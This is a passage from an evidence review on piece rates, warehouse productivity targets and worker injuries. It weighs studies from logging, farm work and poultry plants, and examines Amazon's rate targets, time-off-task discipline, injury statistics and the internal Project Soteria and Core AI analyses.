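The main rival explanation is that logging was becoming safer anyway. Axelsson, in *The Mechanization of Logging Operations in Sweden*, found that the accident rate among chainsaw operators fell by 48 percent between 1970 and 1990. In 1990 the rate was 17 for machine operators, compared with 63 for chainsaw operators. The decline among chainsaw operators averaged about 3 percent a year. That is too slow to explain a 30 percent fall within a year or two, but it would explain about half of a 30 percent fall over five years. The end of piece rates may also have caused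 some of the long decline.

The Work Environment Fund study also found no evidence that output had dropped. This is surprising because Bender and colleagues cite more than a dozen case studies in which output rose with pay for performance or fell without it. If the Fund's study is right, the loggers' extra risk had gained the companies very little.

*Performance Pay and Work-Related Health Problems* (DeVaro and Heywood, 2017) makes a similar comparison across many British industries, using data on workplaces in 2004 and 2011. It uses *fixed effects*, a method that in effect compares each workplace with itself at the two dates. This removes permanent differences between workplaces, such as those between a quarry and an office. Workplaces had more bone, muscle and joint ailments, and more absence through illness, when they used performance pay. The method can't rule out changes in the work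 or the staff over those seven years.

DeVaro and Heywood also found that the ailments seemed to reduce employers' financial performance and product quality. Performance pay still improved financial performance on balance, much as a faster pace did for the invented warehouse.

### Following the same workers

Artz and Heywood (2015), in *Performance Pay and Workplace Injury*, made the strongest attempt to separate the effect of pay from differences between the workers who choose it. They used a US survey that has followed one generation since 1979. In a simple comparison, workers on piece rates and bonuses had more injuries. They then accounted for attitudes to risk, compared the same worker under different types of pay, and finally limited that comparison to time with the same employer. Injury risk still rose substantially when blue-collar workers moved to piece rates or bonuses.

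The last comparison controls for anything fixed about the person or the firm, such as strength, clumsiness or a badly run plant, but not for other changes that happen when the pay method changes. For example, a worker who moves from the stockroom to the production line may get a piece rate and a more dangerous job at the same time. Artz and Heywood also grouped piece rates with bonuses, and some bonuses depend only loosely on speed.

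Estimates of how performance pay affects working hours can depend heavily on whether a study follows the same people over time. In *Does Performance Pay Influence Hours of Work?*, Green and Heywood (2022) found that British workers on performance pay worked 2.4 or 1.7 more hours a week than others, depending on how such pay was defined. When they followed individuals through changes in pay, the differences shrank to 0.7 and 0.8 hours. They estimated that about two-thirds of the extra hours came from the kind of people who took those jobs. The remaining increase in long hours looked large enough to be a main cause of worse health only among blue-collar laborers.

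These figures make it plausible that piece rates raise injuries among manual workers by roughly 15 to 40 percent. In the European survey, the gap of 5.7 points implies an injury rate of about 13.6 percent for manual workers on other kinds of pay, so piece rates would raise their risk by around 40 percent. If selection accounted for two-thirds of that gap, as it did for British hours, the increase would be about 14 percent. The Swedish result is close to the higher figure, because accidents fell by 30 percent after piece rates ended, so they had been about 43 percent higher before. But selection may not affect injuries as it affects hours, and if fitter people choose piece rates, the true effect could be larger.

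Böckerman and colleagues found no link between accidents and a package of management practices in Finland that included performance pay. This result doesn't count heavily against the other findings, because the rest of the package may have made work safer.

### Effort that shows in the body

A few researchers measured workers' bodies instead of relying on self-reported injuries. Foster and Rosenzweig (1994) studied farm workers in the Philippines and measured their health by body mass index (weight relative to height). If two workers eat the same amount and neither is ill, the one who loses more weight has probably used more energy. According to Bender and colleagues, Foster and Rosenzweig found that workers on piece rates had a lower body mass index, after allowing for calories eaten, illness and earlier body mass.

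This is good evidence that piece rates made people work harder, since it doesn't depend on anyone's description of their own effort. The evidence of harm is weaker. Losing weight is a bad sign in a poor laborer with little to spare, though not in everyone, and it is different from an injury such as a hurt back.

In a few experiments, researchers randomly assigned people's type of pay, so neither the choice of job nor its dangers could explain the results. Green and Heywood report that when Timio and Gentili (1976) assigned manufacturing workers to piece rates or hourly wages, the piece-rate workers consistently had higher levels of stress hormones. Allan and colleagues later ran two experiments measuring cortisol, a stress hormone, in saliva. Bender and Skåtun note that cortisol was higher under performance pay in both experiments, and that each participant in the second experienced both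 kinds of pay.

The experiments show that pay by output can put people under physical stress, but they were not designed to test whether this stress leads to injury after months or years. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned workers to piece rates and then counted their injuries, and doing so for long enough would be expensive and ethically awkward.

Andelic and colleagues (2022) looked for longer-term effects in British medical tests. After correcting for who receives performance pay, they found that it was associated with a 16-point rise in systolic blood pressure, enough to move someone from a normal reading to hypertension. Like the European estimate of 23.9, this very large figure came from a statistical correction, so its direction is more believable than its size.

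### Piecework in the heat

Muscles produce heat as they work, so farmworkers who pick faster in hot weather get hotter at the same air temperature. *Impacts of Climate Change and Heat Stress on Farmworkers' Health* (El Khayat, Halwani and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies of workers at ferneries, which grow ornamental ferns. For every additional 100 kilocalories workers used, their odds of reaching a core temperature of 38°C rose by 12 percent. Breaks for water and shade would help, but pieceworkers earn nothing during them.

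Little direct evidence exists on whether piece rates injure workers. El Khayat and colleagues reviewed 92 studies of farm workers and heat, 65 of which were cross-sectional (they surveyed people at one time). Three studies of heat illness named piece rates as a possible cause, but only Spector and colleagues measured the association, finding an odds ratio of 6.20 (95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 34.54).

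That interval runs from a very small effect to a very large one. If 25 percent of hourly workers had symptoms of heat illness, a figure chosen only for illustration, an odds ratio of 6.20 would mean that about 67 percent of pieceworkers had them. The bottom of the interval would put that share at 27 percent and the top at 92 percent. The data suggest that pieceworkers had more symptoms, but the estimate of six is too imprecise to be repeated as an established figure.

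Arcury and colleagues found no significant association between piecework and heat illness. This does not necessarily contradict Spector's result, because a true effect near the bottom of that interval would be very hard to detect.

Kidney injury is a more serious outcome, and researchers can detect it with blood tests instead of relying on workers' memories. Moyce and colleagues tested the blood of farm workers in California and found more acute kidney injury among those on piece rates. Piece rates may not have caused the difference, though. Growers may use them for harder crops or at hotter times of year, and the workers who accept them may be those who most need the money.

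Piece rates could protect some workers by leaving them free to slow down. Bender and Skåtun describe a study by Pan and colleagues (2021) in which farm workers on performance pay reduced their effort more than hourly workers did during very hot periods and raised it when the weather was cooler. Whether workers slow down may depend on how much pay they can afford to lose that day. Green and Heywood cite research on California vineyards, where workers pruning vines for piece rates spent fewer hours on each acre but worked about the same number of hours in total. They apparently used their greater speed to earn more rather than to go home before the afternoon heat.

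### Line speed and the birds each worker handles

The largest recent study of pace and strain in American factories, *Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study (PULSE)* (Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues, 2025), uses "piece rate" to mean the number of birds or parts a worker handles each minute, regardless of how the worker is paid. The US Department of Agriculture had asked the researchers whether faster slaughter lines harm workers. They surveyed 1,047 people at eleven chicken plants, where the lines that remove the birds' internal organs ran at about 140 to 175 birds a minute.

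Each worker's strain score was their peak hand force divided by the greatest force that a professional guideline allows at that worker's level of hand activity, so a score above 1.0 is over the limit. About four in five of the poultry workers were over it. In an earlier study of 4,321 manufacturing workers, people over the limit had twice the risk of carpal tunnel syndrome of those with the least exposure.

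The speed of the main line made no difference to the average score, which was 1.4 at both the slowest and the fastest plants. But the average was higher among workers who handled more items, at 1.1 in the third with the slowest personal pace for their job and 1.3 in the third with the fastest. The estimated difference before rounding was 0.24 (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.06 to 0.42). If the earlier findings on carpal tunnel syndrome apply to poultry work, a difference of that size would raise the risk by about a fifth.

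Staffing explains much of the contrast, because the faster plants had hired enough people to keep each worker's pace about the same. At the fastest plants, an average of 7.8 workers hung live birds on a line moving at 182 birds a minute, or about 23 birds each. At the slowest plants, 6.1 workers hung 149 birds a minute, or about 24 each.

Hand activity is one of the two components of the strain score, so workers who handle more birds will tend to score higher almost automatically. This makes the link between pace and strain weaker evidence than it may seem. The survey answers are a more independent check. In the survey, 40 percent of workers reported moderate to severe work-related pain in the past year, but those with a faster personal pace did not report it more often.

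The healthy worker effect could be hiding a difference. Seventy percent of the workers with such pain had felt it within three months of being hired, and anyone who quit then was not questioned. Only 18 percent of workers at the fastest plants had been there for five years or more, compared with 35 percent at the slowest. The researchers had wanted to compare each plant with itself at two speeds, but the plants could not do this.

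The study also found that 44 percent of workers with moderate to severe pain had not told a supervisor or the plant nurse, so an employer's own records can miss many cases. Nobody knows whether unreported pain is more common among people who work at a faster pace, but a researcher relying on those records would have to assume that it isn't.

Officials and industry groups have since quoted the study selectively. FSIS, the department's food safety agency, cited the finding on line speed in February 2026 when it proposed to let plants run faster. The finding is accurate, but it comes from plants that had mostly added workers or slowed individual lines to compensate. If a plant speeds up without doing either, each worker has to handle more birds. The National Chicken Council, an industry group, acknowledges in *Independent Study Finds No Correlation* that adequate staffing offset the extra risk.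 The California Department of Public Health overstated the pain workers reported, writing in 2026 that more than 80 percent had reported working in pain. About that share were over the strain limit, but only about half that share reported moderate to severe pain.

Hourly pay doesn't guarantee a safe pace either. Davies, Park and Stansbury studied increases in California's minimum wages between 2000 and 2019. According to the Upjohn Institute's *Higher minimum wages bring an unexpected cost* (2026), a 10 percent increase led to about 4 percent more injuries among low-wage workers, or two more a year for every 1,000 of them. This may be because employers who have to pay more per hour demand more output in return. They can do that without a piece rate by setting a quota and disciplining anyone who misses it.

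## How does a warehouse rate bear on a single worker?

Amazon pays its warehouse workers by the hour, so a picker, who takes ordered items from shelves, earns the same whether she picks 200 items an hour or 300. She is under pressure to hurry because software times her through her scanner and compares her with others doing the same job, and managers can warn and eventually dismiss her if she is among the slowest.

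### Ten hours at a picking station

In Amazon's robotic warehouses, a picker stands at a station while robots bring shelves to her. She takes an item, turns and puts it in a bin. Managers may post the expected rate, in items per hour, on a whiteboard or send it to her scanner.

Four pickers told the staff of the Senate HELP Committee that Amazon expected them to pick 350 or 450 items an hour. Those figures may not be typical. In an internal Amazon study from around 2021, the average picker actually picked 2,398 items in a ten-hour shift, which is about 266 an hour excluding breaks, or one every 13½ seconds.

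Amazon also sets a *takt time*. Manufacturers use this term for the pace they need to meet demand, but at Amazon it means the time between one scan and the next. Some workstations have a timer that restarts at every scan. One worker told the staff that he had to average 13 seconds or less between scans over the whole shift, and that stretching, restroom visits and machine faults all counted against him.

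After a ten-minute trip to the restroom, he would have to scan an item every 11.1 seconds for the next hour of work to bring his average back to 13 seconds. If he spread the recovery over four hours, he would have to scan one every 12.5 seconds.

### When the scanner stops

A third measure, *time off task*, limits how long a worker can pause. In *Declaration of Alexsis Stephens* (Stephens, 2020), an Amazon human resources director said under oath in July 2020 that the software added up every gap of more than five minutes between scans, excluding scheduled breaks. A worker risked discipline only if her total for the shift exceeded 30 minutes and was the highest of anyone in her job.

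Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023) gave managers at the company's Staten Island warehouse in New York this scale of penalties:

- A first written warning for 30 to 59 minutes in a day.
- A final warning for 60 to 119 minutes, or for another 30 to 59 minutes within twelve months of a first warning.
- Dismissal for two hours or more, or for another 30 minutes within twelve months of a final warning.

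The manager first had to ask the worker for an explanation and could deduct time for a real obstacle, such as a fault in the work-tracking system. Stephens thought restroom visits were unlikely to get anyone into trouble. But in December 2023, according to an Amazon spreadsheet that the Senate staff obtained, a worker said he had been idle for 48 minutes because he had needed the restroom several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

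Workers could also be disciplined for well under 30 minutes off task. Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) describes a New Jersey worker's 2018 reprimand for six minutes off task.

Workers may be fired more often for time off task than for a low rate. Amazon (2020) told three members of Congress in a letter that its warehouse in Fall River, Massachusetts, had dismissed 25 of its roughly 3,800 employees for time off task and two for low output between January and October 21 of that year. However, Amazon had suspended discipline for low output from March 18 to October 6 because of the pandemic, so the low-output figure covers only about three months.

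Amazon has since loosened the policy somewhat. It announced in *Update on our vision to be Earth's Best Employer* that it would average time off task over a longer period so that managers would focus on real operational problems.

### Someone is always slowest

Stephens said Amazon set the expected rate at the 25th percentile of workers' performance over the previous five weeks, meaning that 75 percent of workers were already meeting it. The software proposed warnings for the slowest 5 percent in each job, so missing the target did not by itself lead to a warning. Repeated warnings could end in dismissal.

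When Amazon resumed this discipline in October 2020, it reduced the share to 3 percent. By September 2024 the share was back to 5 percent, according to the Senate HELP Committee. The rule covers entry-level workers who have spent at least 160 hours with the company and at least five hours in the job that week.

Suppose twenty pickers have rates of 205, 210, 215 and so on up to 300 items an hour. The software flags the slowest five percent, which here is one person, the picker at 205.

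| Situation | Slowest picker | Target that 75 percent meet | Pickers flagged | Half the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 205 | 230 | 1 | 115 |
| Everyone handles 20 more items an hour | 225 | 250 | 1 | 125 |
| Instead, the slowest picker leaves and someone who handles 250 takes her place | 210 | 235 | 1 | 117.5 |

If everyone speeds up, the slowest picker goes from 205 to 225 items an hour and is still last, although 225 would have put her ahead of three colleagues at their original pace. If she alone sped up, to 211, she would avoid being flagged, but the software would then flag the colleague who handles 210. With a fixed minimum of 200, none of the twenty would be flagged at their original pace.

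The last row shows that the target can rise even if nobody speeds up, because replacing slow workers changes the group that sets it. A New York Times investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, found that before the pandemic Amazon lost about 3 percent of its hourly workers each week, counting departures for any reason.

This pressure may have been much weaker, because an Amazon document from October 2020 limited automatic warnings to workers below half the expected rate. Most slow workers would therefore have had little to fear from the automatic system. The software would flag no one in the example, since nobody is anywhere near that slow. Some pressure would remain, because the threshold rises with the target. A picker at 120 items an hour would be above the threshold at the start but below it once everyone else had sped up.

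It is unclear how long Amazon applied this condition. The company's letter to Congress a few weeks later didn't mention it, and the Senate staff could not establish whether it still applied in 2024. It doesn't seem to have protected workers earlier. Reuters reported that in October 2017 a manager warned a New Jersey worker that he could be dismissed when his rate fell to 164 scans an hour, about 94 percent of the target of about 175.

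The ranking may also affect workers who don't know about any exemption. Stephens said that warehouse kiosks alerted people who fell into the slowest 5 percent, but that workers could not see the proposed warnings or learn that a manager had dropped them. A picker could therefore spend weeks worrying about a warning that nobody intended to give her.

### Shelves that come to the picker

In a traditional warehouse, a picker walks between shelves. The walking is tiring, but it gives her arms and back a break from lifting and reaching. Robots remove most of that walking. An investigation by the news organization Reveal found that Amazon expected about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and as many as 400 in robotic ones, according to a summary in Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication.

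A picker has 36 seconds for each item at 100 items an hour, and nine seconds at 400. Over nine working hours, she reaches for 900 items at the lower rate and 3,600 at the higher one. This comparison probably overstates the usual difference, since 400 was the top of the range. Targets also vary widely with the building and the goods. In Fall River, Amazon's sample targets for pickers in 2020 were 21 to 36 items an hour.

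The robots also affect the timing of the work. Shelves often arrive one right after another, so a picker has little rest between them unless Amazon programs a gap. An internal team proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each new shelf, but Amazon decided against it. If a picker took four items from every shelf at ten seconds each, a ten-second pause would lower her rate from 360 items an hour to 288. Whoever sets the gap can therefore change her pace considerably without saying anything to her.

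### Peak season

Orders rise during sales events such as Prime Day and in the weeks before Christmas. Stephens said Amazon could reset targets weekly at these times, instead of about once a quarter. If workers hurry one week, their speed can help raise the next week's target. Targets don't always change at these times, however. Amazon told Congress that it left the Fall River targets unchanged for Prime Day in 2020. The company also said that it typically pauses trials of new safety measures during peak periods, because it doesn't allow experiments then.

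Some warehouses hold "power hours", in which workers compete for small prizes by working as fast as they can for 60 minutes. Amazon's written policy forbids prizes for speed, but workers posted notices of such contests as recently as 2024. Many workstations also have games that advance faster when the worker works faster. Amazon told managers through an internal auditing program that people who played them became 20 percent more productive over time, though this may be because keener workers are more likely to play. In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon said the games were voluntary and not meant to make people work faster.

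Amazon seems to discipline workers less when it most needs staff. An internal chart shows that warnings for low speed dropped in mid-August 2019, stayed low for the rest of the year and jumped in the first week of January. Some workers believed that managers used warnings to shrink the workforce after the holiday rush. The chart is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't prove it, and the drop began well before the holiday season.

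### What the software decides

In September 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles unfair labor practice complaints, that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* reported that Amazon dismissed about 300 workers at a Baltimore warehouse, around 10 percent of the staff there, for inefficiency in roughly a year.

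Amazon then said its own lawyer had been wrong. According to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, the company told reporters it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed people. Even in the letter, the lawyer acknowledged that managers could stop a warning if they accepted the worker's explanation.

Stephens later gave a more detailed account under oath, though on Amazon's behalf in a lawsuit against the company. She said that managers reviewed the proposed warnings each week, frequently exempted people and always spoke to a worker before issuing a warning. The Staten Island guidelines described a similar process for time off task, in which the software found the gaps, the manager asked about them, and human resources staff approved the warning.

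Managers can also change the targets. Amazon said packers at Fall River complained in 2019 that their targets were too high for the size of the products they handled. The site checked its data and adjusted the targets.

But the software determines which workers managers look at, and managers have targets of their own. Two junior managers told the Senate staff that their bosses required them to speak to the slowest workers every shift. One said that when her results were poor, her bosses blamed her for not having enough of these conversations. When a warehouse missed its daily goals, its managers had to explain why to regional leaders. A manager who excused too many slow workers might therefore have to answer for it.

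So the rate is an AI objective only in a limited sense. Calculating a percentile and listing the slowest workers takes simple arithmetic, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the ranking software searches for ways to get more work out of each person. The firm does that when it sets targets, designs stations and decides how much slack to leave. More sophisticated programs direct the work itself, and their objective isn't always speed alone. Amazon says its algorithms steer pickers toward items stored between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this has reduced the forces on their lower backs by an average of 5 percent.

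French inspectors found that supervisors in Amazon's French warehouses could see the time of each scan, the number of items a worker had scanned in the past hour and any interruptions, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. *Employee monitoring*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, describes an alert that flagged workers for going too fast when they scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one. That alert would prevent few back injuries, since even the fastest packing rate that American workers reported, 600 items an hour, allows six seconds for each item.

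France's data protection authority fined Amazon €32 million over this monitoring in December 2023. Amazon said it would switch off the speed alert and wait 30 minutes instead of ten before reporting a scanner as idle, according to SecurityWeek. In December 2025 France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million and ruled that some of the real-time tracking was lawful, as PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports.

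Amazon called its warehouse management systems "industry standard" in Insurance Journal's *French Regulator Fines Amazon for ‘Intrusive’ Staff Surveillance* (2024), and other operators may well track their workers in a similar way. But Amazon was defending itself, and its remark doesn't show that anyone else ranks workers and warns the slowest. The evidence for that rule concerns only Amazon.

### Whether these are quotas

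Amazon said in 2022, "It's a misconception that Amazon has quotas. We do not." In 2023 it added that it did not require employees to meet specific speeds or targets, and in 2024 it said it had no "fixed quotas". The wording matters because some states now regulate warehouse quotas.

The 2024 statement is defensible, since targets differ between jobs and buildings and change over time. The 2023 statement is much harder to accept. Amazon had given Congress exact targets for Fall River in 2020, including 21 items an hour for gift wrappers. One worker gave the Senate staff a photograph of a whiteboard listing expected rates of 250 and 600 units an hour, and the staff saw a similar board on a tour of a Maryland warehouse. At another warehouse, managers were told under an auditing program to check that a worker could state his target of 250 items an hour.

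Amazon's better argument is that its expectations are reasonable because it asks only for what most of a site's workers already achieve. That gives workers some protection against a manager who invents an impossible number. But it shows only that most current workers can keep up now, not what the pace does to them over several years. Taylor also pointed to men who managed his task, and his evidence had the same limitation.

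## Do warehouse rates raise injuries?

Warehouse rates probably raise injuries, at least among people who pick items in robotic warehouses, but nobody has measured the effect well. Amazon records more injuries than other warehouse companies, and several of its internal teams linked injuries to the pace of work. Another internal team disagreed, and a judge in Washington State found the state's case unpersuasive. Almost all of this evidence is about Amazon.

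### How Amazon's injuries compare

US employers send yearly injury figures for most warehouses to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. Each recordable injury falls into one of three groups. In a *lost-time* case, the worker misses work. In a *light-duty* case, she keeps working but can't do her regular job. The third group covers injuries that need more than first aid but don't keep the worker from doing her regular job.

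The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) uses these figures to calculate Amazon's cases per 100 full-time workers. The Center, a coalition of labor unions, argues that Amazon's workers should unionize, but the underlying numbers are Amazon's own.

| Year | Lost time | Light duty | Other | All recordable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
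| 2022 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

Between 2020 and 2024, lost-time cases fell by more than half, while light-duty cases rose by about a third. Some of this change may reflect what Amazon does after an injury. When a picker strains her back, the company records a light-duty case if it finds her a seated job and a lost-time case if it sends her home.

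The choice of measure matters even more when comparing companies. In 2024, Amazon's warehouses had 6.2 recordable cases per 100 workers, and other companies' warehouses had 3.7. The Center prefers to compare "serious" injuries, meaning lost-time and light-duty cases combined, for which the rates were 5.9 and 3.0. Light-duty cases account for all of that gap. Amazon's warehouses had 4.9 of them per 100 workers, compared with about 1.5 elsewhere, and had a lower rate of lost-time cases. The total recordable rate is probably the fairest comparison, because it doesn't change when a company gives an injured worker an easier job. None of these figures include unrecorded injuries.

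Amazon compares its injury rate with the rate for warehouses with more than 1,000 employees, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at 5.4, rather than with the 4.8 rate for all warehouses. In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon pointed out that the buildings in this comparison have 1,400 employees on average, which is a reasonable argument for comparing them with other large buildings. But by the Center's count, Amazon employs 79 percent of the people who work in warehouses that large, so it is mostly comparing itself with itself. If Amazon's rate were 6 and the rate at every other large warehouse were 3, the group average would be about 5.4. Amazon would then seem only 12 percent worse than the benchmark, despite having twice the injury rate of its peers.

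Amazon does better in its courier and delivery business, where it reported 6.3 recordable cases per 100 workers in 2023 against an industry average of 9.7. However, many people who drive its delivery vans work for contractors, so their injuries don't count toward Amazon's rate, while the industry average presumably includes many drivers.

A high injury rate doesn't show that pace is the cause, because Amazon's warehouses may also differ from others in their goods, equipment, share of new workers, and how carefully managers record injuries.

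### Did injuries fall as speed rose?

Amazon argues that speed does not cause injuries, because its recorded injuries fell as its deliveries got faster. It said its US recordable injury rate fell by 28 percent between 2019 and 2023, and its lost-time injury rate by 75 percent.

"Speed" in this argument means delivery speed. Amazon said it delivers sooner by storing products closer to customers and cutting the number of delivery steps. A parcel can then arrive earlier without anyone picking faster, so the comparison is weak evidence about what happens when a picker has to handle more items an hour.

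The timing of the improvement also weakens the argument. In a letter to Amazon included in the Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C*, the committee's chairman, Bernie Sanders, cites a fall in injury rates of nearly 27 percent from 2019 to 2020, when pandemic precautions slowed the work. That is almost all the improvement Amazon reported for 2019 to 2023. The rate rose by about a fifth in 2021 and did not return to its 2020 level until 2023.

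The improvement since 2021 is harder to dismiss. The rate fell from 7.9 that year to 6.0 in 2024, and Amazon reported further drops in 2025 of 16 percent in its US warehouses and 19 percent in its US courier business. These drops would bring the rate to about 5, more than a third below its 2021 peak. The company credits robots that lift and sort packages, better-designed workstations and training. Such changes could make the work safer at any given pace. Without figures for how many items each worker handled over those years, outsiders can't tell whether or how the pace changed.

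In 2021 Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025. The Center takes that to mean a rate of 3.3, half the 2020 level, so even a rate of 5 would miss the goal. The drop of 16 percent would bring Amazon's warehouses to about 5.2, roughly 40 percent above the rate other warehouses recorded in 2024. The comparison is rough because the Center's figures end a year before Amazon's.

Amazon recorded 1,032 lost-time and light-duty cases in the week of its July 2024 Prime Day sale, about a third more than the 770 the week before. But these are counts, and people work longer hours during sales. If everyone added a fifth ten-hour shift to the usual four, hours would rise by 25 percent, and injuries per hour would be up by only about 7 percent. According to the Strategic Organizing Center, the Senate staff found that injury rates also peaked in Amazon's busiest weeks. Faster work could explain that,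 but so could tiredness from overtime or a shortage of staff. Amazon filled only 71 percent of the jobs it needed to fill for Prime Day in 2021.

### Project Soteria

In the first months of the pandemic, Amazon's injury rate fell to about 40 percent below its 2019 level. The company started a study called Project Soteria to find out why. The Senate HELP Committee staff obtained several of the project's reports, but not the earliest ones or the underlying data.

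The team analyzed more than four million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. It tested 42 variables that might have affected injuries, including staffing, customer demand, the weight workers lifted, and disciplinary warnings. Injuries were most closely associated with the number of orders at a site, the number of items a worker handled per hour, and the total weight the worker lifted. Workers who had been hurt before were also more likely to be injured.

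At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for low speed and was even higher after a second or final warning. The team suspected that stress and fear of dismissal caused the increase, which fits what workers told the Senate staff.

But the injury could also have started before the warning. A picker whose shoulder has begun to ache may slow down, get a warning, and report the injury two weeks later. Her risk would appear to rise after the warning even if the warning had no effect. To rule this out, the team would have needed to compare warned and unwarned workers who were equally slow and equally sore.

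The team also studied "flexible time", meaning vacation and other paid or unpaid time off that workers could take when they needed it. For an average full-time employee, each additional 15 hours reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 percent. When Amazon seemed to be considering a cut in unpaid time off from 40 hours to 26, the team predicted that reported injuries would rise by 25 percent. These estimates don't quite match, because losing 14 hours would raise injuries by only about 16 percent if every 15 hours had the same proportional effect. The team may have thought time off matters more to people who have little of it.

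Rest could easily prevent some injuries by giving strained muscles time to recover. Time off may also keep some injuries from being reported. A worker with a sore back who has time off left can stay home for two days without telling the company why. If she has none left, she may have to report the pain to be excused from heavy work.

### Why 2020 is hard to interpret

In early March 2020, Amazon stopped monitoring workers' rates and gave them unlimited unpaid time off, which lasted until May 1. About two weeks later, it paused warnings for low speed. During the same weeks, it also introduced measures to stop COVID-19 from spreading. Injuries fell sharply from the middle of March.

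Soteria's researchers concluded that pausing the warnings had helped reduce injuries. They could adjust for the variables they had measured, but they had no comparison group of similar warehouses where Amazon made the other changes and kept issuing warnings. If every site makes the same changes at nearly the same time, the effects of each change are hard to separate statistically.

The pandemic may also have lowered the injury rate without making the job any safer. With unlimited time off, people who were sore, ill or worried could stay home, and those who kept working may have been fitter. Some injured workers may also have avoided the first-aid room for fear of infection.

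The 2021 rise in injuries is some evidence that the earlier drop was not just a one-time oddity. Amazon had brought back the limits on time off in May 2020 and the warnings that October, and the pace of work picked up again as pandemic precautions eased. All these changes came before or during the rise, so yearly figures can't show which mattered most.

A small experiment could have given much better evidence. The team seems to have proposed testing more flexible time at a limited number of warehouses, leaving the others for comparison. It also wanted to keep the warnings paused while it continued to study them. Amazon's leaders rejected both ideas.

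### Safety without slowing down

The leaders asked instead for "more granular recommendations" that would reduce injuries without lowering productivity or delaying deliveries. Soteria's August 2020 report therefore treated the question as one of *constrained optimization*, which means making one quantity as large as possible while keeping another within a limit. The analysts looked for

maximum rate, subject to: likelihood of injury ≤ a chosen threshold

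They calculated that the rate for pickers in robotic warehouses could rise 21 percent, from 282 items an hour to 341, with no more injuries than before. But Amazon would also have to fill every post, which meant raising staffing by 26 percent, increase unpaid time off more than sevenfold, and issue many more warnings, even though the same report linked warnings to injuries.

This way of posing the problem protects workers from becoming worse off, but it also stops safety improvements from reducing injuries. Full staffing and much more time off would presumably have reduced injuries among people picking 282 items an hour. In the optimized plan, the higher rate would cancel that reduction and leave injuries unchanged.

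The Senate staff found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan, and the company says it never used Soteria's work. But in August 2020 the team recommended cutting the share of workers flagged for warnings about slow work from 5 percent to 3 percent, a change Amazon later made for a time.

The team also tested job rotation at a warehouse in Washington State from April to June 2021. When pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on another job, their musculoskeletal disorders fell by half. Their average picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. This suggests that protecting workers' health needn't reduce output for long.

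The result may also have been luck. Suppose the warehouse had 500 pickers and normally recorded six musculoskeletal disorders a year for every 100 of them. It would expect seven or eight cases in three months, and could easily have four by chance. Amazon considered extending the trial to eight more sites in 2022, which would have been a sensible way to check. The company has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation, but the Senate staff could not establish whether this was related to the trial.

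### Faster workers who got hurt less

In 2022 Soteria's researchers again reported that injuries seemed to rise with the pace of picking and stocking shelves in robotic warehouses. They proposed the 10-to-15-second pause between shelves, which Amazon later rejected. Before deciding, the company's head of workplace safety asked Core AI, another internal team made up of economists, engineers and scientists, to check Soteria's analysis.

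Core AI came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In data from May 2020 to March 2022, it found no statistically significant evidence that working faster caused injuries. Workers who averaged 250 items an hour had a little over half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that some workers were intrinsically more likely to get hurt, which it called higher "frailty", and that these workers also tended to be less skilled and slower.

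This is plausible, because people differ in strength and experience, and a skilled picker may work both faster and more safely. But Core AI measured how fast people worked, not the target that managers set. Speed and targets can have opposite relationships with injuries, as an invented example shows. Two warehouses each have equal numbers of skilled and unskilled pickers, but one sets a higher target.

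| Target (items per hour) | Pickers | Actual speed | Injuries per year per 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Skilled | 260 | 4 |
| 200 | Unskilled | 200 | 8 |
| 250 | Skilled | 280 | 5 |
| 250 | Unskilled | 250 | 12 |

Within each warehouse, the faster pickers have at most half as many injuries as the slower ones. Faster workers also appear safer when speed is compared with injuries across all four groups. Yet both skilled and unskilled pickers have more injuries under the higher target, and the average rises from 6 to 8.5 per 100 workers. The unskilled pickers suffer most because they can reach 250 only by giving up rest and care, while the skilled ones exceed it comfortably.

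Core AI's team acknowledged in its report that workers facing high targets might rush and get hurt more often per item handled, but the team had no data on the targets.

The team also could not follow individuals over time. It compared a worker's speed with her injuries on the same day, so it could not tell whether working slowly had caused an injury or resulted from one. A worker in Pennsylvania told the Senate staff that he used to pick 212 items an hour and could manage only 55 after injuring his shoulder. Someone like him could make slow work look dangerous in Core AI's data. The same problem affects Soteria's finding about warnings, where it would make discipline look more harmful than it was.

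Frailty and pace may well both matter. A frail picker might be safe at 150 items an hour but not at 250. If so, a lower target would protect her, whatever made her frail.

Austin Nichols, a member of Core AI, later testified that Soteria had not controlled for confounding factors, and he disputed that pausing warnings had caused the drop in injuries. He was probably right that the evidence for that effect was inadequate. But his team's report evaluated only the proposal to slow the robots, not whether warnings or a lack of time off led to injuries, so Amazon goes too far when it calls all of Soteria debunked.

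Core AI recommended canceling the trial of longer gaps between shelves, and Amazon agreed. The team first suggested testing extra paid breaks or more flexible time off, then settled on short safety meetings every two weeks instead of every four for workers in their first six months. Amazon concluded that the extra meetings reduced musculoskeletal disorders among those workers. The Senate staff thought the measure superficial, but if the result is sound, some injuries could have been prevented without lowering the work rate.

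### A limit of 1,940 picks

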